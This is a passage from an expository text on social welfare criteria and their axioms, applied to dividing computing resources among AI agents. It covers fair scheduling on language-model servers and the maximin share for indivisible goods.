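In the cluster example, the schedules are P = (1, 20, 20), Q = (4, 12, 12), R = (5, 6, 6) and S = (5, 6, 9), and each finished job counts as one unit of utility for everyone. Suppose this undervalues Amara's long jobs, and each is worth ten of anyone else's. Multiplying her utilities by 10 gives P = (10, 20, 20), Q = (40, 12, 12), R = (50, 6, 6) and S = (50, 6, 9).

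The sums are now 50, 64, 62 and 65, so the utilitarian choice moves from P to S. The lowest utilities are 10, 12, 6 and 6, so the maximin choice moves from R and S to Q. Nash welfare still ranks Q first.

Everyone finishes the same number of jobs as before. The option with the highest sum changes from P to S because S now gives Amara 40 more units than P, up from 4, while her colleagues still lose 25. The maximin choice changes because Boris has replaced Amara as the worst-off person under R and S. Nash welfare multiplies the gains, so multiplying Amara's utilities by 10 also multiplies all four products by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

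Other changes to the numbers affect the criteria differently. One is to add 100 to all of Amara's utilities, including her utility if the cluster stays locked. Another is to treat each additional job as worth half the previous one for everyone, so that u jobs give a utility of 1 − 2^(−u).

| Change | Utilitarian choice | Maximin choice | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R and S | Q |
| Amara's utilities × 10 | S | Q | Q |
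| Amara's utilities + 100 | P | P | Q |
| Each further job worth half the last, for everyone | S | R and S | S |

### Which comparisons each criterion uses

The economist Amartya Sen used changes like these to classify criteria by the information they need, and d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) built on his approach in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. The method is to decide which changes to the numbers lose no real information, then require that the group's ranking stay the same under all of them. For example, if only the order of Amara's own utilities is meaningful, any change that preserves that order should leave the group's ranking the same.

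| What the utilities convey | Changes that must make no difference | Criteria that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | A separate increasing function for each person | None of those considered here |
| Also the relative sizes of each person's own gains | A separate positive multiplier and constant for each person | Nash welfare, if the disagreement point changes too |
| Who is better off than whom | One increasing function for everyone | Maximin, leximin |
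| Who gains more than whom | One positive multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Utilitarian |
| Both levels and gains across people | One positive multiplier and one constant for everyone | Utilitarian, maximin, leximin, generalised Gini |

Maximin and leximin therefore need comparisons of levels, and the utilitarian criterion needs comparisons of gains and losses. Nash welfare needs neither, but it depends on the relative sizes of each person's own gains, so the last change in the earlier table moved it to S.

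Prioritarian sums require more information about utilities than any row of the table provides. If g is the logarithm, Q ranks first, but adding 100 to everyone's utility puts P first. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) describe a different family, the Kolm–Pollak orderings, which use exponential functions. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility leaves these rankings unchanged, but multiplying everyone's utility by the same number can change them. With the function 1 − 2^(−u), for example, S ranks first, but dividing everyone's utility by ten puts P first. A prioritarian therefore has to say either what a utility of zero means or how large one unit is. A sufficiency criterion's threshold also has to mark the same standard of living or service for everyone.

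Rough comparisons of welfare are often enough. Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, notes that some outcomes can be ranked by their totals even when units of welfare are only partially comparable. Suppose one of Amara's jobs is worth k of anyone else's. The sum ranks P first for any k below 5.3, Q first from there to 9, and S first beyond that. Someone who doubts that k is above 5 can therefore choose P without knowing k exactly. Maximin is more sensitive to k in this case, since its choice changes from S to Q once k passes 1.5. It requires less information than the sum, but an error about who is worst off can still change its choice.

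### Arrow's impossibility theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that rank outcomes for a group using only people's own rankings. Arrow required a rule to produce a complete and transitive group ranking whatever people prefer. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must too (the weak Pareto condition). The group's ranking of two outcomes must also depend only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). When there are at least three outcomes, the only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

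Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the size of each person's gains doesn't help if those gains can't be compared across people. With only two outcomes, each person has two welfare numbers, and multiplying both by a positive number and adding a constant can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. For example, Amara gets 4 under Q and 5 under S. Multiplying by 100 and subtracting 400 turns these into 0 and 100, so the size of the gap carries no information.

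Blackorby and Bossert conclude that the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to allow welfare comparisons between people. Arrow's theorem is an objection to the claim that one can rank outcomes for a group impartially from individual rankings alone, but not to maximin or the utilitarian criterion, because both use information that his framework excludes.

Nash welfare makes no comparisons between people. It escapes the theorem by violating independence instead, because its ranking of two outcomes depends on a third, the disagreement point. If disagreement leaves the cluster locked, Q beats P by 576 to 400. If Boris and Carmen could each finish 10 jobs elsewhere, the gains would be (1, 10, 10) under P and (4, 2, 2) under Q, and P would win by 100 to 16, even though nobody's utility under P or Q has changed. Anyone who uses Nash welfare to judge fairness, and not only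 to predict a bargain, has to defend letting Boris and Carmen's better alternatives count against Amara.

### The Pigou–Dalton and Hammond conditions

Two conditions express concern for the worse-off without specifying a whole criterion. In *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, Sakamoto (2020) defines both for a change that affects two people and leaves everyone else's utility unchanged.

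The Pigou–Dalton condition covers transfers in which the worse-off person gains exactly what the better-off person loses. If the better-off person is still at least as well off as the other person afterwards, the transfer must not make the outcome worse. For example, (4, 8) must rank at least as high as (2, 10). Applying the condition requires comparing both welfare levels and gains. The utilitarian criterion satisfies it by ranking the two outcomes equally, and a prioritarian sum satisfies it by ranking (4, 8) higher.

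Hammond equity drops Pigou–Dalton's requirement that the gain equal the loss. It ranks (3, 4) at least as high as (2, 10), although one person gains 1 unit and the other loses 6. Bosmans and Ooghe describe this as approving a transfer no matter how leaky it is. Hammond equity compares only welfare levels, and any change acceptable under Pigou–Dalton is also acceptable under it. Maximin and leximin satisfy Hammond equity. The utilitarian criterion violates it because the total in this example falls from 12 to 7. A prioritarian sum using the square root also violates it, since that sum falls from 4.58 to 3.73.

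### A theorem that leads to leximin

Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies four conditions, provided that it must rank every possible list of utilities:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which utility.
- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- Independence: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two.
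- Hammond equity.

With two agents, we can show that (3, 4) must be better than (2, 10) by comparing both with a third outcome, (2.5, 2.8). Hammond equity ranks the third outcome at least as high as (2, 10), since the worse-off agent gains and the other loses but is still better off. Strong Pareto ranks (3, 4) above the third outcome, since both agents gain. By transitivity, (3, 4) is better than (2, 10). Independence ensures that this holds even if the third outcome is not available. The same steps work whenever one outcome has the higher minimum, and anonymity covers cases in which a different agent is worst off. If the minimums are equal, strong Pareto favours the outcome in which the better-off agent has more utility, so the resulting ranking is leximin.

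With more agents, one can apply the two-person judgement repeatedly. Hammond equity allows a move from (1, 10, 10) to (1.5, 4, 10), and then to (2, 4, 4). Two agents have each lost 6 units so that a third could gain 1. Enough such steps lead to the case raised earlier against maximin, in which a million agents each lose heavily for a tiny gain to one. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) proves more generally that, given independence and unrestricted utilities, a rule that is equitable in conflicts between two people is equitable in the same sense for the whole group.

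An opponent of leximin would reject Hammond equity because it ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sen thinks this objection is much weaker if we can't compare gains between people, since "the loss is much larger than the gain" then has no meaning. He finds it reasonable to give the worse-off of two people priority when gains can't be compared, but doubts that this makes sense when one person's interests conflict with those of a billion others. The weak point is the requirement that a conflict between two people have the same answer whoever else is present and however many such conflicts there are, which someone who accepts Hammond equity for two people can reject.

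Leximin also has a practical drawback, because a tiny change in one person's utility can reverse its ranking. Sakamoto gives the example of (1, 2) and (1, 3). Strong Pareto ranks (1, 3) higher, but if the first person's utility in (1, 2) rises from 1 to 1.000001, leximin reverses the order. No criterion can satisfy both strong Pareto and Hammond equity and avoid such jumps. This matters if an AI system estimates utilities from data, because an error in the sixth decimal place can then decide the ranking.

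### Theorems that lead to the sum

d'Aspremont and Gevers derive the utilitarian criterion from anonymity, strong Pareto, independence and the assumption that gains are comparable between people but levels are not. Take (2, 9) and (5, 6), which both add up to 11. If levels can't be compared, subtracting a constant from one person's utilities in both outcomes makes no difference. Subtract 2 from the first person's utilities and 6 from the second's. The outcomes become (0, 3) and (3, 0), which anonymity ranks equally. The original pair must therefore rank equally too. Any two outcomes with the same sum reduce to the same thing in this way, and strong Pareto then ranks a higher sum above a lower one.

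A defender of maximin would reject the subtraction because it hides that the first person was worse off in both outcomes. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that their assumption about comparability builds in the lack of concern for distribution. When they assume that levels of welfare are comparable, instead of gains, and add two conditions that the utilitarian criterion also satisfies, they obtain leximin. Much of the disagreement between the two criteria is therefore already contained in the choice of which welfare comparisons to allow.

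If both levels and gains are comparable, more criteria satisfy the conditions. Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that only leximin and criteria that always prefer a higher sum remain if the ranking must also be separable. A ranking is separable if people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. This excludes the generalised Gini criterion. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it ranks (4, 12, 20) above (5, 6, 20), by 6.0 to 5.9. If the third person has 5 in both outcomes instead of 20, it ranks (5, 6, 5) above (4, 12, 5), by 5.05 to 4.55. Sakamoto considers separability the least legitimate of the usual conditions, and shows that weakening it allows the Gini criterion again. His doubt seems reasonable, because how urgent someone's claim is may depend on whether others are worse off.

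Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 reaches a weighted sum from premises about gambles. Unlike his equal-chance argument, it doesn't involve imagining oneself in other people's positions. Its premises are:

- Each member's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so that the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its results.
- The group's ranking of gambles satisfies the same axioms.
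- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranks them equally.

It follows that the group's welfare has the form

W = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

for some fixed weights c₁, …, cₙ, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. The third premise makes the group's valuation depend only on the members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each member the average of their two utilities, and it must also give the group the average of its two valuations. A function that always turns averages into averages in this way is linear. A stronger Pareto condition ensures that the weights are positive.

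Opponents usually reject the second premise. Suppose that Amara and Boris both need a licence that only one of them can have, and that giving it to either would be equally good. Harsanyi's axioms then imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Boris. As Sen recounts, Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair procedure might itself make the choice better.

Sen also questions whether the utilities that the theorem adds up measure welfare. Suppose that an observer judges two people's welfare to be (2, 5) in one state and (0, 10) in another, and prefers the first because it is more equal, despite its lower sum. The observer's choices among gambles could still satisfy Harsanyi's axioms, with utilities of (4, 7) and (0, 10). These utilities have a higher sum in the first state because they already include the observer's attitude to inequality. The theorem would then hold even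 though the observer cares how welfare is distributed.

It doesn't provide a way to compare utilities between people either. Multiplying Amara's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 doesn't change the ranking, so the three premises don't fix the weights. Requiring equal weights is meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a shared scale.

### Nash's axioms

Nash's theorem of 1950 concerns which outcome two parties should agree on, given the utilities they could reach and the disagreement point. He assumed that they can also agree on gambles between outcomes, and that at least one agreement would benefit both. The solution must meet four conditions:

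- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get equal gains.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- Contraction: if some agreements that the parties didn't choose become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

Only the rule that selects the agreement with the largest product of gains meets all four conditions. Scale invariance lets us rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). Because the parties can use gambles, no available agreement can then give them a total above 2. (If one did, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would raise the product.) We can therefore enlarge the problem to a symmetrical one that contains every available agreement and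 still allows no total above 2. In this larger problem, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). By the contraction condition, (1, 1) is also the solution before the enlargement, and scale invariance lets us convert it back to the original utilities.

The result extends to larger groups. If the three agents may use a lottery, Nash's solution for the cluster changes from Q to running P with probability 7/18 and Q otherwise. This gives expected utilities of about (2.8, 15.1, 15.1) and a product of 647, compared with 576 for Q.

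A utilitarian or a defender of maximin would reject scale invariance as a condition of fairness because it requires ignoring the difference between someone who needs a medicine to survive and someone who would find it mildly convenient, if their preferences among gambles have the same shape. Ignoring that difference is reasonable when nobody can compare the two people's needs, or when the aim is to find terms both would accept, but it is hard to defend when reliable information about need is available.

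### Finding a shared scale for artificial agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its expected total reward, the sum of the numbers its designer assigns to what happens at each step. If Amara's agent receives 10 points per finished job instead of 1, every way of behaving earns ten times as much, so the best behaviour stays the same, although training may run more or less smoothly. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the number of steps is fixed. If the agent can prolong the task, a positive constant gives it a reason to do so.

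We can't tell from the agents' behaviour whether a point of reward for Amara's agent is worth as much as a point for Boris's. Adding up their rewards gives the most influence to the agent whose programmer happened to choose the largest numbers. Maximin instead favours an agent with small numbers, because it looks badly off. The same problem arises when a system infers people's utilities from their choices.

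To compare people's welfare, one can at least ask whether it would be better to be oneself in one situation or someone else in another. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) traces this thought experiment to Arrow, who called it extended sympathy. It doesn't work for two reward functions, because they offer no experience to imagine. When agents act for people, the comparison has to be between the people they represent. Even if everyone reports honestly, the designer has to supply the scale, and there are three common ways to do so.

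**Normalising to a range of 0 to 1** sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. If the locked cluster is one of the outcomes, this divides Amara's utilities by 5 and her colleagues' by 20. P becomes (0.2, 1, 1) and Q becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), so the sum ranks P first, by 2.2 to 2. The method removes arbitrary units, and a designer can apply any criterion afterwards. *On relative egalitarianism*, for example, defends a relative version of leximin as a rule for a benevolent third party.

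But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a schedule that gives Boris 60 jobs and the others none. His utilities are now divided by 60, the totals become 1.53 for P and 1.6 for Q, and Q ranks first, although the new schedule itself comes last. Arrow similarly objected that adding an option everybody considers the worst can change the order of the top options. Fixed reference points, such as a locked cluster for 0 and sole use of it for 1, solve this problem. But normalising still treats the distance between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one principal stands to lose a job and another would merely wait a little longer for a report.

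Asking what each principal would pay for an outcome gives a common unit for comparing welfare, and real payments provide some evidence of how much people care. But willingness to pay also depends on wealth. If Boris has a large company budget and Amara is a student, he may offer $50 for a job while she can offer only $5 for one that matters more to her than his does to him. Maximising the total then favours whoever has more money. The measure is much easier to defend if the winners compensate the losers. Suppose that each job is worth $1 to Boris and Carmen and $3 to Amara. Moving from S to P gains Boris and Carmen $25 between them and costs Amara $12, so they could pay her $15 and all three would be better off. The agents could then agree on P without comparing anybody's welfare. If nobody pays, weighing the $25 against the $12 is only a comparison of welfare that gives more weight to the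 richer person's wishes.

**Counting resources.** A designer can compare machine-hours, tokens or storage instead of utilities. These are easy to measure, and rescaling a reward function doesn't change them. The approach resembles Rawls's use of primary goods. Sen objected to primary goods, as d'Aspremont and Gevers report, because people differ in how well they can turn goods into what they need, often through no fault of their own. The objection applies here too. An equal split of the 100 machine-hours in the earlier example gives Amara two-thirds of a finished job and each of her colleagues 33 finished jobs. Sen proposed measuring what people are able to do or be. Counting finished jobs comes closer to that, but it doesn't measure how much each job matters.

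For routine sharing among principals with comparable needs, resources are probably the best of the three measures, because everyone can check them and nobody's programming choices influence the result. Measuring by resources also removes most of the disagreement between the criteria. When a fixed number of hours is the only thing to divide, maximin, Nash welfare with equal disagreement points, the generalised Gini criterion and any strictly prioritarian sum all lead to equal shares, and the utilitarian criterion is met by any division that uses every hour. Where needs differ greatly, as in Amara's case, the designer still has to judge how much each principal's results matter.

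## Dividing resources among agents: methods and limits

An equal split wastes part of a resource when some agents can't use their whole share. Suppose a network link carries 10 units of data per second, and three agents want to send 2, 4 and 8. An equal split gives each agent 3.33. The first agent needs only 2, so 1.33 units go unused while the other two run short.

### Filling a shared link

Network engineers avoid this waste with a procedure called progressive filling, which raises every agent's rate from zero at the same speed. When all three rates reach 2, the first agent has everything it asked for, so its rate stops rising. The other two agents split the link's remaining 4 units equally, which brings each of them to 4 and uses the link's full capacity.

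Engineers call this allocation max-min fair. Leximin selects it uniquely, but maximin does not, because rates of 2, 2 and 6 have the same minimum.

Agents also have no reason to exaggerate their demands. If the third agent asked for 20 instead of 8, it would still get 4. If the link divided its capacity in proportion to demand, the same exaggeration would raise that agent's rate from 5.7 to 7.7.

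The procedure extends to a whole network. Suppose agent A sends data across two links, with capacities of 10 and 4, while B uses only the larger link and C only the smaller. All three rates rise to 2, which fills the smaller link. A and C stop there, and B continues up to 8, for a total of 12. The highest possible total is 14, but reaching it means giving A nothing, since each unit for A takes one unit from each of B and C. Maximizing Nash welfare gives A about 1.8, and the total falls between 12 and 14.

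Other problems with divisible resources have no such simple procedure, but a computer can still solve them easily. The designer adds a variable t, requires every agent's utility to be at least t, and makes t as large as possible. If the utilities and the limits on resources are linear, this is a linear program, and standard software solves very large ones. To get a leximin allocation, the designer fixes the utilities of the agents who can't rise any further and repeats the calculation for the rest.

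### Several resources at once

Jobs on a cluster need processors (CPUs) and memory in different proportions, so it is unclear what an equal share would be. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes applying max-min fairness to users' dominant shares. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they take of any one resource, and that resource is their dominant resource.

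In one example, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 3/9 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU. When there is room, the scheduler starts a task for the user who holds the smaller share of their dominant resource.

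| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (after a tie) | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 GB |

The CPUs have now run out. A is running three tasks and B two, and each has a dominant share of two-thirds.

Ghodsi and colleagues wanted to preserve two properties that max-min fairness has for a single resource. Each of n users should do at least as well as they would with a private cluster 1/n the size of the shared one, and no user should gain by misstating what their tasks need. Several natural alternatives lack at least one of these properties.

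One alternative is to add up each user's shares of all the resources and make the sums equal. Suppose a cluster has 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB, and each of the second's needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. With equal sums, the first user runs 15 tasks and the second runs 20. The first user would do better with half the cluster, which could run 17.5 of their tasks. Dominant resource fairness gives each user 17.5 tasks.

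Another method is to give everyone an equal share of each resource and let them trade in a competitive market. In the example with 9 CPUs, this leads to the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, about 4.1 tasks for A and 1.6 for B, and leaves no memory idle. But B can raise that to 1.8 tasks by falsely claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

A scheduler designed to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible is even easier to cheat. If two users each need 1 CPU and 2 GB per task, the one who claims to need 2 CPUs appears to make better use of the machines and gets priority.

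Dominant resource fairness suits users who don't trust one another, but it leaves some capacity idle. Like any rule that counts resources, it doesn't account for how much the tasks matter.

### Servers for language models

Servers that run large language models must divide their capacity among many users and agents that send requests at once. If a server handles requests in order of arrival, one client that sends many requests can slow down everyone else. Many providers therefore limit each client's requests per minute, but such a limit restricts clients even when the server has spare capacity.

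*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied max-min fairness to clients sharing a language model. Its scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, measures service in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Counting requests instead would be unfair, because a client whose requests average 2,000 tokens would get ten times the service of one whose requests average 200. Tokens the model writes count for more than tokens it reads, because it has to produce them one at a time.

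The scheduler keeps a running count for each client and takes the next request from the client with the lowest count. It updates the counts as the model generates each answer, so it doesn't need to know the answer's length in advance. When a client returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises its count to the lowest count among the waiting clients. Otherwise the client could save up unused service and later crowd out the others.

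Sheng and colleagues prove that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive differs by at most

2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

Here w_p and w_q are the weights on read and written tokens, L is the longest permitted input and M is the number of tokens that fit in one batch. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the period, so a client can't fall further and further behind. The paper also shows that any scheduler that never interrupts a request and never leaves usable capacity idle must sometimes allow a gap of w_q × M. Since the term for written tokens is normally the larger one in the formula, the guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible.

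Later schedulers measure different things. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal token counts can involve very unequal hardware use, and keeps one counter for fairness to users and another for resources. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) aims for approximate max-min fairness while reusing stored computation when requests begin with the same text. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) uses fair shares and a deadline for each token to protect well-behaved clients from delays that heavy users cause.

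An agent's task can involve hundreds of requests, each depending on the last, and a user who needs the finished task may not care about steady progress. Suppose two agents arrive together with tasks that would take 4 and 10 minutes using the whole server. If they share it equally, they finish after 8 and 14 minutes. If the shorter task goes first, it finishes after 4 minutes and the longer one still finishes after 14. *Justitia* (2025) applies this idea by serving agents one after another, in the order they would have finished under fair sharing. The method requires estimating how much work each agent has left, which is often difficult because an agent may hit an error and have to try again.

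Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, avoid such predictions by tracking how far sharing has already delayed each agent. Their basic measure is

slowdown = (running time when sharing + waiting time) / running time alone

They then adjust it for how busy the server is, so a value above 1 means an agent has received less than an equal share of the capacity. A three-minute wait quadruples the time of a one-minute task but adds only 5% to an hour-long one, so the measure gives priority to short tasks. That is sensible if users expect short tasks to finish quickly, but less sensible if each minute of waiting is equally bad for every user.

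One of their experiments shows how a typical agent can gain at the expense of the worst-off. When an agent pauses to use a tool, such as a web search, the server can keep the agent's stored work in memory or clear it to make room for others. In a test with 100 agents, keeping the work in memory lowered the median adjusted slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because some agents were stuck waiting for memory.

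Duru serves the most delayed agents first and admits an agent that has waited too long even when memory is tight. In its developers' tests, it reduced slowdown at the 99th percentile by an average of 44.4% compared with leading systems. Its throughput was between 91.8% and 127.4% of theirs, so fairness led to little or no loss of throughput in these tests. Reducing 99th-percentile slowdown is still a weaker goal than maximin, because among 1,000 agents, the ten slowest could wait far longer without changing the 99th percentile.

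### Shares for connections, agents or principals

All these methods require someone to decide who is entitled to a share. Internet protocols had long aimed at fairness between flows, where a flow is a single transfer of data between two programs. In *Flow Rate Fairness*, Briscoe (2007) attacked this practice, arguing that fairness is owed to people, companies and other principals, not to flows. Giving every flow an equal rate doesn't limit a person's total share, because one person can open many flows.

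Users can exploit max-min fairness between connections by opening more connections or keeping them open longer. If one user opens nine connections on a link with capacity 10 and another opens one, the first gets 9 units of capacity and the second gets 1. Briscoe reported that file-sharing programs were already doing this on a large scale.

He also objected that rates are a poor measure of benefit, because the value of a unit of data might differ by a factor of ten billion between a text message and a video. He proposed sharing out the burden that users place on one another, measured by how much data each user sends through congested parts of the network. Unlike maximin, this holds people accountable for the delays they cause, regardless of how well off they are. His point about who should get a share doesn't depend on that proposal, and it applies to every welfare criterion that counts agents.

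The Virtual Token Counter stops users from getting a larger share by adding agents, but only as far as the operator can identify its clients. A hundred agents on one account share a single allocation, but a user with several accounts gets several. Lee and colleagues give an equal share to each task's root agent, the one that starts the task, and divide that share among the helpers it creates. With four processors and eight active tasks, each task is entitled to half a processor. If one task has five agents with requests outstanding, each is entitled to a tenth of a processor. Creating more helpers therefore doesn't increase a task's share, although a user who starts five separate tasks still gets five shares.

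### Why indivisible goods are harder

Agents often have to divide up a set of items that can't be split individually, such as machines, appointments or tasks. Finding the maximin allocation of these items can be very hard, even when there are only two agents and they agree on what each item is worth.

The reason is a link to the partition problem, the task of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total. The list 10, 9, 7, 2, 2 adds up to 30, but no group adds up to 15, and the best split is 14 and 16. Partition is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and that such a method could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

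Suppose a list of numbers adds up to 2B, and for each number there is one good that both agents value at that number. However the two agents divide the goods, their utilities add up to 2B, so the lower utility is at most B. It can reach B exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. A fast method for finding maximin allocations would therefore solve every partition problem quickly.

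Leximin and Nash welfare are also hard to maximize, because they too are highest when both agents get B. The utilitarian criterion is easy to maximize if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, since each good can go to whoever values it most. For two agents, the other criteria are hard in practice only when the numbers are very large. With small numbers, a program can list every total that some group of goods reaches. With many agents, the problem is hard even when the numbers are small, though general-purpose software can often solve cases of moderate size.

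Computer scientists have therefore looked for fast methods that come close. They call this the Santa Claus problem, after a Santa who wants the least happy child to be as happy as possible. How close they can get depends on the children's tastes:

- If all the children value each present alike, fast methods get as close to the best minimum as one likes, though they take longer the closer they get.
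- If each present has a fixed value but some children have no use for it, an algorithm published in 2020 guarantees nearly a quarter of the best minimum.
- If values can differ in any way, Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna showed in 2009 how to guarantee a fraction that shrinks slowly as the problem grows.

Bezáková and Dani proved in 2005 that no fast method for allocating indivisible goods can always guarantee more than half of the best possible minimum, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions. A designer who says that a system "maximises the minimum" over such goods may therefore be describing its goal rather than its result.

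### Reaching maximin through local deals

The methods described so far use a central program to divide resources. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) asked whether agents could reach a maximin allocation on their own by exchanging goods in small groups. Each agent starts with some goods, and a deal can move goods between any number of agents.

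A rule that accepts a deal only if it narrows the gap between two agents' utilities without reducing their total can end trading before the minimum utility is as high as possible. Suppose agent 1 values good r at 3 and good s at 12, while agent 2 values them at 5 and 7. Agent 1 has r and agent 2 has s, so their utilities are 3 and 7. Swapping would give them 12 and 5. This would raise the minimum from 3 to 5, but the rule would reject the swap because the gap would widen from 4 to 7.

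Endriss and colleagues propose equitable deals instead. A deal is equitable if the lowest utility among the agents who take part is higher afterwards than before. The swap meets this condition. Checking whether a deal is equitable requires only the utilities of the agents involved.

Any sequence of equitable deals ends in a maximin allocation if the agents continue until no such deal is left. Every equitable deal improves the allocation by the leximin criterion, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and they must eventually stop because there are finitely many allocations. If they stopped at an allocation whose minimum utility could be higher, moving straight to a maximin allocation would raise the utility of every worst-off agent. All of these agents would take part in the move, so it would itself be an equitable deal, which contradicts the assumption that none was left.

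In one example, three agents start with utilities of 0, 6 and 9.5, and the third holds both goods. If it gives one good to the first agent, the utilities become 5, 6 and 8.5, which is already a maximin allocation. If it then gives the other good to the second agent, they become 5, 6.5 and 8. This second deal is equitable but doesn't raise the overall minimum. The two agents involved can't know that without asking the first how well off it is, so agents who check only their own deals can't tell when they have reached a maximin allocation.

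The proof allows deals of any size, and large ones may be unavoidable. Suppose three agents each hold one good. The first wants only the second's good, the second wants only the third's, and the third wants only the first's. Everyone starts with a utility of 0. Any swap between two of them leaves at least one at 0, so only a three-way exchange is equitable. With 100 agents in the same kind of circle, the only equitable deal involves all 100. Endriss and colleagues prove more generally that, for any deal that can't be split into separate deals among separate groups of agents, there are utilities and a starting allocation that make that exact deal necessary.

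Local deals also face the partition problem. When two agents value everything alike, an equitable deal is a more even split of the same goods, and they can stop only once they know that no split is more even than the one they have.

The agents must also be willing to accept deals that leave them worse off. In the example with three agents, the third gives up 1.5 units and gets nothing in return. Endriss and colleagues show that agents who accept only deals that benefit themselves reach the highest total utility if they can pay one another. Without payments, agents reach a Pareto efficient allocation if they also accept deals that leave them no worse off and benefit someone else. Endriss and colleagues suggest that equitable deals suit agents whose owners have jointly paid for something, such as an observation satellite, and that total utility is a better goal for online commerce between strangers.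 An owner would have to build the willingness to accept losses into an agent, and would probably do so only if the other owners did the same.

### The maximin share

A maximin share, which the economist Eric Budish introduced in 2011, is a guarantee for one agent and, despite the name, a different idea from maximin. It is the most the agent could be sure of getting, by its own valuation, if it had to divide all the goods into n bundles, one for each member of the group, and then got the bundle it liked least.

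Suppose Amara and Boris share four identical machines overnight, and each machine can finish either one of Amara's jobs or ten of Boris's. Each would divide the machines two and two, so Amara's maximin share is 2 jobs and Boris's is 20. An even split gives both of them their maximin shares. Under maximin, however, Amara gets three machines and Boris one, because 3 is the highest possible value for the smaller of their job counts. Boris then finishes 10 jobs, half his maximin share.

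Like Nash welfare, the guarantee does not require comparing utilities between people. If each of Boris's jobs counted as a tenth of a unit, the maximin allocation would change to two machines each, but each person's maximin share would still be worth two machines.

Two agents can always both get their maximin shares by having one divide the goods into two bundles as evenly as it can and letting the other choose. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang showed that this guarantee can be impossible with three or more agents, even if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods. The known shortfalls are small. For example, Feige, Sapir and Tauber found a case with three agents and nine goods in which every allocation leaves some agent with at most 39/40 of its share. *Maximin Share Allocations Beyond Weakly Lexicographic Valuations* (2026) describes restricted cases in which every agent can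 always get its full share, such as when each agent assigns only two different values to goods.

Much of the research asks what fraction of their maximin share all agents can be guaranteed. When an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items, Kurokawa and his co-authors proved that two-thirds is always possible, and others later raised this to just over three-quarters. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) raised it to 10/13 (about 0.769) in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. The best general guarantee is now 7/9 (about 0.778), according to *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (2026). *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (2026) cites higher guarantees for small groups, 11/12 for three agents and 4/5 for four.

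Calculating even one agent's maximin share is hard, again because of the partition problem. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (2025) shows that a fast method can still give every agent at least 7/9 of its share. The guarantees are weaker when goods can replace one another, so that a second machine is worth less than the first. In that case, an allocation can guarantee every agent a third of its share.

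Another way to relax the guarantee is to have each agent imagine dividing the resources into more bundles than there are agents. With three agents, everyone can get something they value at least as much as the worst of the four bundles they would make themselves. This may be easier to explain to a principal than a promise of 7/9 of the maximin share.

### What Nash welfare guarantees

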